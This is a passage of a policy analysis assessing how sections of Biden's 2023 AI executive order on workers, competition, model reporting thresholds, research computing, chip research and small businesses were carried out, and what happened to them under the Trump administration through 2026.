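Sections 6(a)(ii) and 6(b) provided no new help to workers who lost jobs to AI in 2024. Under them, the department produced an unpublished report, voluntary guidance for employers, and an explanation of pay rules for people still in work. Critics can fairly object that Biden commissioned studies and guidance when the people at risk needed income and training.

The usual reply is that a president cannot appropriate money. Only Congress could have raised unemployment benefits nationwide or created a new fund for displaced workers. There was also a case for studying the problem first. The CEA put 10% of workers in potentially vulnerable occupations but had little evidence that AI was already displacing them.

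That reply covers new benefits, but Biden could also have published the report and asked Congress to act on it. The department could have tried to write binding rules under laws it already enforced. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that statutes such as the Fair Labor Standards Act give the department room to do more about AI.

In June 2026, Trump's Labor Department used existing money to offer Rapid Reskill grants under WIOA's existing authority for National Dislocated Worker Grants, according to the Congressional Research Service. Applicants did not have to point to a mass layoff, because the department treated the "broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI" as the qualifying event. The grants pay for career services and training, even if neither the layoffs nor the new jobs are related to AI. Biden's officials could have tried the same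 approach, although the evidence of disruption was weaker in 2024 and money spent this way is not available for other layoffs.

The debate has moved towards acting before the evidence is complete. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In June 2026 Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. It is starting with four states and several large employers, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Raimondo warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy", a far more urgent tone than the Labor Department's 2024 guidance.

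### The department since January 2025

The department withdrew the pay bulletin because Trump had revoked the order behind it, according to a notice in the Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins*. The law did not change, so the insurance clerk in the example would still be owed $90. The same list still includes bulletins from 2020 and 2023 on the hours of people who work from home, with no note of withdrawal, but her employer and the department's investigators no longer have current guidance that deals directly with her software.

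The principles were never legally binding, but the revocation ended agencies' duty to consider promoting them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* reports that the administration rolled back many protections and removed relevant documents, which the paper does not name, from public websites. The institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour protections, also criticised Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for leaving out workplace rights, surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. Enforcement may have weakened too. Freking (2026) reports in *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation* that Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, said the department had fired most of the staff who protect federal contractors' workers from discrimination.

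The department has concentrated on skills in place of Biden's guidance. The Action Plan called for "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI, which the department would pay for from available discretionary funds, according to HR Dive. In August 2025 the department encouraged states to spend WIOA money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published an 11-page framework for teaching people to use AI. Both are voluntary, the Congressional Research Service notes. The department also opened a training fund for priority industries, and 4 of the first 14 grantees included AI-related sectors among their targets. These programmes and the Rapid Reskill grants offer displaced workers more practical help than Biden's order did, but they do little for people whose employers use AI to watch, rate or dismiss them.

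The Action Plan also gave the department an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* describes a research lab that will combine public and private data on jobs, skills, productivity and AI use. It lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Walmart and several recruitment companies, but no trade unions.

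In August 2026, Keith Sonderling, then the acting Labor Secretary, said the department had signed agreements with many technology companies because "the government does not have the data," according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Economists including Brynjolfsson had urged the department in an open letter in autumn 2025 to make better data on AI and jobs a top priority, according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap big tech and others for AI workplace data*.

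Company records could fill some of the gaps the CEA found in 2024, especially if the department can link firms' use of AI to what happens to their workers. But many of the partners sell AI or hiring software and have a stake in how AI's effects on jobs are seen. Sonderling expects AI to assist workers and create more jobs than it destroys. Outside researchers will need enough detail to check the department's conclusions, but he has promised only that it will publish its findings.

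## Competition and small developers

The White House also worried about which companies would control AI. Developers of large language models need data, chips and cloud computing, and Kelly, the NEC aide, said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that the latest models could cost more than $100 million to train. Few start-ups can raise that much. Kelly feared that AI would entrench "a couple of big players", leaving customers with less innovation, worse products and sometimes higher prices.

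Her figure soon looked low. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs could reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Investors may fund challengers, so high costs alone don't prove that only a few firms can survive. But some of the investors with the most money and computing power were the large technology companies that Kelly was worried about.

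Kelly presented the AI order as a continuation of Biden's July 2021 order on competition across the economy, which the podcast transcript misdates to March. The 2021 order created the White House Competition Council and made the NEC director its chair. The NEC's existing formal role in competition policy may help explain why Biden did not give it another in section 5.3 of the AI order. Trump revoked the 2021 order in August 2025.

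### Agencies' duty to promote competition

In section 5.3(a), Biden told the head of every agency developing AI policies or regulations to use their powers to promote competition. This included addressing concentrated control of key inputs, stopping unlawful collusion, preventing dominant firms from putting rivals at a disadvantage, and creating opportunities for small businesses. He set no deadline and asked for no reports, so it is hard to tell what agencies did differently as a result.

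The clearest application was in the government's own purchasing. Days after Biden signed the order, the OMB released a draft memorandum on how agencies should use AI. Kelly said that, under one paragraph, agencies were to consider competition when buying AI and avoid contracts that encouraged "self-preferencing". A cloud company would be doing this if it steered an agency towards its own AI model over a rival's.

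The OMB issued the final memorandum in March 2024 and another on purchasing that autumn, in which it advised agencies on how to avoid depending on a single supplier. Trump's OMB replaced both in April 2025. It also warned agencies about being locked in to one supplier in its new purchasing memorandum, so Biden's policy on this point partly survived.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had set it up as an independent commission, so Biden encouraged it to consider using its powers, including its power to write rules, instead of ordering it to. In 2023 the law still protected commissioners from dismissal over policy disagreements, and they decided whether to open a study or a case.

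On 25 January 2024, less than three months after the signing, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency study business practices without a specific law enforcement purpose. The study covered three partnerships between a cloud company and an AI developer. By January 2025, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

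FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received large ownership stakes or rights to profits, a share of some revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers got discounted computing power but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

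The staff identified three possible problems. A cloud company might limit the computing power available to its partner's rivals. Contracts and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to switch suppliers. And the cloud companies, which all build AI models themselves, could learn sensitive technical and financial details about their partners. The staff did not conclude that any of this had harmed competition, and they stressed that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

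Biden's encouragement may have helped, but his order probably deserves little credit for the study. The FTC had carried out similar studies for decades, and its staff attributed this one to gaps in public knowledge about the deals, which the press had covered in late 2023. The staff cited the order for its definition of generative AI, not as a reason for the study.

### The case against intervention

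Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible problems. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson argued that AI might be the biggest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant, and that regulators who rushed in could stifle that challenge or drive it abroad. He also thought a quick study of three partnerships was too narrow a basis for predictions about the industry.

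Sceptics can go further and argue from the staff's findings that blocking these deals might have left fewer serious competitors. A start-up that needs billions of dollars for computing has to get the money from someone. The deals gave OpenAI and Anthropic cash, cheaper computing and a route to customers, and both developers compete with their backers' models. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries in 2024 into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and later closed both.

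This is a strong argument against banning such partnerships but a weaker one against monitoring them. A cloud company can finance a rival and still gain the power to hold it back, through exclusive terms or an eventual takeover. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies had recognised that a takeover was possible. Ferguson himself wanted the FTC to prevent large companies from controlling AI developers in order to limit competition from them.

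Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

### The reporting rules for large models

Ferguson also warned that hasty regulation could entrench large companies. Critics can make the same objection to the reporting rules in section 4.2 of Biden's order, which covered training plans, safety tests and how developers protected their models from theft. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over far more revenue than a start-up can.

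Section 4.2(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, set thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The thresholds were based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or the number that a group of linked computers could perform each second. The table restates them in terms of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time. The conversion assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that rate in training, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

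| What the developer or owner had | Threshold | Approximate equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model of any kind | More than 10²⁶ operations | 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | 70,000 chip-hours, or $140,000 |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast links | A maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 chips |

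For the first row, one chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives about 70 million hours.

The order named no companies, but its thresholds suggest which ones had to report. A developer of general-purpose models would have had to spend well over $100 million on computing for a single model to reach the model threshold, which only the richest developers and those with wealthy backers could afford. The cluster rule applied to owners of enormous data centres. A start-up that trained a modest model, or built a product on someone else's, was far below both thresholds.

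The objection that the reporting rules would hurt small developers fails for general-purpose models. The rules placed the burden on the largest developers, for whom reporting would have cost little compared with training. A newcomer trying to match them would also have had to report, but it would have needed a similar budget.

The objection is stronger for biology. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because of concern about biological weapons, and a small biotechnology company could have reached it for roughly the cost of employing one scientist. The general threshold could also have covered smaller developers over time as computing became cheaper, although Biden told the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date. Trump revoked the order, ending the reporting requirement, before its effect on smaller developers could become a problem.

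### Computing power for researchers

Kelly also pointed to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. In section 5.2, Biden gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 90 days to launch a pilot. The NSF did so in January 2024, with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). An earlier task force had recommended such a programme, so the order's main contribution was to get a pilot started by a fixed date.

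The pilot had supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students by the time the NSF was seeking an organisation to run a permanent version, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 projects and had more than 25 private partners, the NSF reported.

The pilot's funding and computing power are less clear. Kelly said the order put $140 million towards it, but the order's text contains no figure. According to the NSF, one of the partners, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips. On the table's assumptions, that is about 1.4% of the computing needed to reach the general reporting threshold. The NSF planned to share those hours among many projects.

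That is enough to test existing models or train small ones, but far too little to build a competitor to OpenAI's best models. The pilot was also mainly for universities, nonprofits and smaller research institutions, although Kelly spoke of helping entrepreneurs. It could help competition indirectly by training people and supporting research that small companies can use, but it relied partly on contributions from the large companies whose power Kelly wanted to limit.

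NAIRR has lasted better than most of the order's competition measures. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Trump's administration made the programme permanent. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a new operations centre for NAIRR with its counterpart in Texas, as Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*. The NSF is providing $35 million over five years to run the centre, according to a company blog post, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close.

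### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Small companies that design AI chips also face high costs, because testing a design requires expensive software, equipment and factory time. Congress had already required the Commerce Department to set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body run jointly with industry, and had provided $11 billion for chip research in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Biden told the department in section 5.3(b) to give the centre a flexible membership structure that would attract start-ups. The department also had to offer small firms more access to equipment, data, designs and training, where the law allowed.

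The department chose Natcast, a nonprofit created in 2023, to run the centre. Natcast opened membership on 30 September 2024, with one category for organisations that develop chip technology and another for those that contribute in other ways, such as investors. It based the first category's basic fee on an organisation's type and size. For an extra charge, these members would be able to use services such as multi-project wafers, which put several customers' designs on one disc of silicon so that they can share the cost. These terms fit what Biden asked for, though a consortium meant to serve the whole industry might well have charged small members less anyway.

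About 200 companies and academic institutions joined the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Natcast ran, but most of what it was meant to offer them never opened. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award. The Justice Department had concluded that Biden's officials broke the law by creating a corporation to act as a government agency without approval from Congress. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Justice Department acknowledged having informally advised those officials that the plan was legal. Natcast laid off its staff, and the Commerce Department dropped plans for three research facilities, including one in New York that was to receive up to $825 million.

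The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Semiconductors* (2026) that the cancellation meant the loss of at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million in administrative costs. In April 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new charter under which it will run the centre itself. By May it had not spoken to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which are supposed to take part. The GAO recommended a detailed plan and timetable, and Commerce agreed.

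Start-ups may still benefit, because the department now plans to invest directly in companies, often in return for shares. But officials have said applicants should request at least $10 million, which could rule out very small firms. The new approach also helps only the companies the government selects, whereas any paying member could have applied to use Natcast's facilities.

### Help for small businesses

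In section 5.3(c), Biden gave the Small Business Administration (SBA) three tasks without deadlines, all involving existing programmes. The White House claim that agencies had finished their work on time is therefore weak evidence that the SBA carried out these tasks.

The first task concerned Regional Innovation Clusters, local networks that help small firms in a particular industry. The SBA had run the programme since 2010. Biden told it to favour clusters that helped plan new institutes to support small businesses developing AI. The SBA funded new clusters in October 2024, including one for agricultural technology in California, but there is no public sign that any of the planned institutes opened. In August 2025, under Trump, the agency sought proposals for up to 20 more clusters, and its *News release 25-70* (2025) listed AI among the priority industries.

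Biden also asked the SBA to prioritise AI when awarding up to $2 million in bonus prizes through its Growth Accelerator Fund Competition. The competition, which began in 2014, funds organisations that advise start-ups. In 2024 the SBA made AI part of one of the competition's three themes and gave 96 awards worth $5.6 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Small Business Administration's Growth Accelerator Fund Competition* (2024).

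The SBA seems to have awarded little or no AI bonus money that year. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *SBA Growth Accelerator Fund Competition Supports Federal Tech Transfer* (2025) reports that the second round gave just over $3 million to 44 partnerships. If the other 52 awards were first-round prizes of $50,000, they came to $2.6 million, and the two rounds account for the whole $5.6 million. In December 2024 the SBA announced a 2025 competition worth up to $9 million.

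The third task had the greatest potential, because it involved much larger sums. Biden told the SBA to review whether small businesses could use its existing programmes to pay for adopting AI, and to change the rules where feasible. The programmes included 7(a), which guarantees part of a bank's loan to a small business, and the Small Business Investment Company programme, which helps private funds invest in small firms. The investment programme alone had reached $53 billion in private and SBA-backed capital by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the SBA's *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. A small change in eligibility could have mattered more than the $2 million in prizes. The SBA does not appear to have published the results of any such review.

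Trump's SBA has focused on helping small businesses use AI. In 2026 it launched a $25 million programme with the AI company Perplexity to offer up to 100,000 small businesses $250 each in computing credits, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the 'Great Equalizer' for Small Businesses*. That may be enough for a shop or a small accounting firm to try AI tools, but it offers little to a company developing a model, since it would pay for only about 125 hours on a single H100 chip at $2 an hour.
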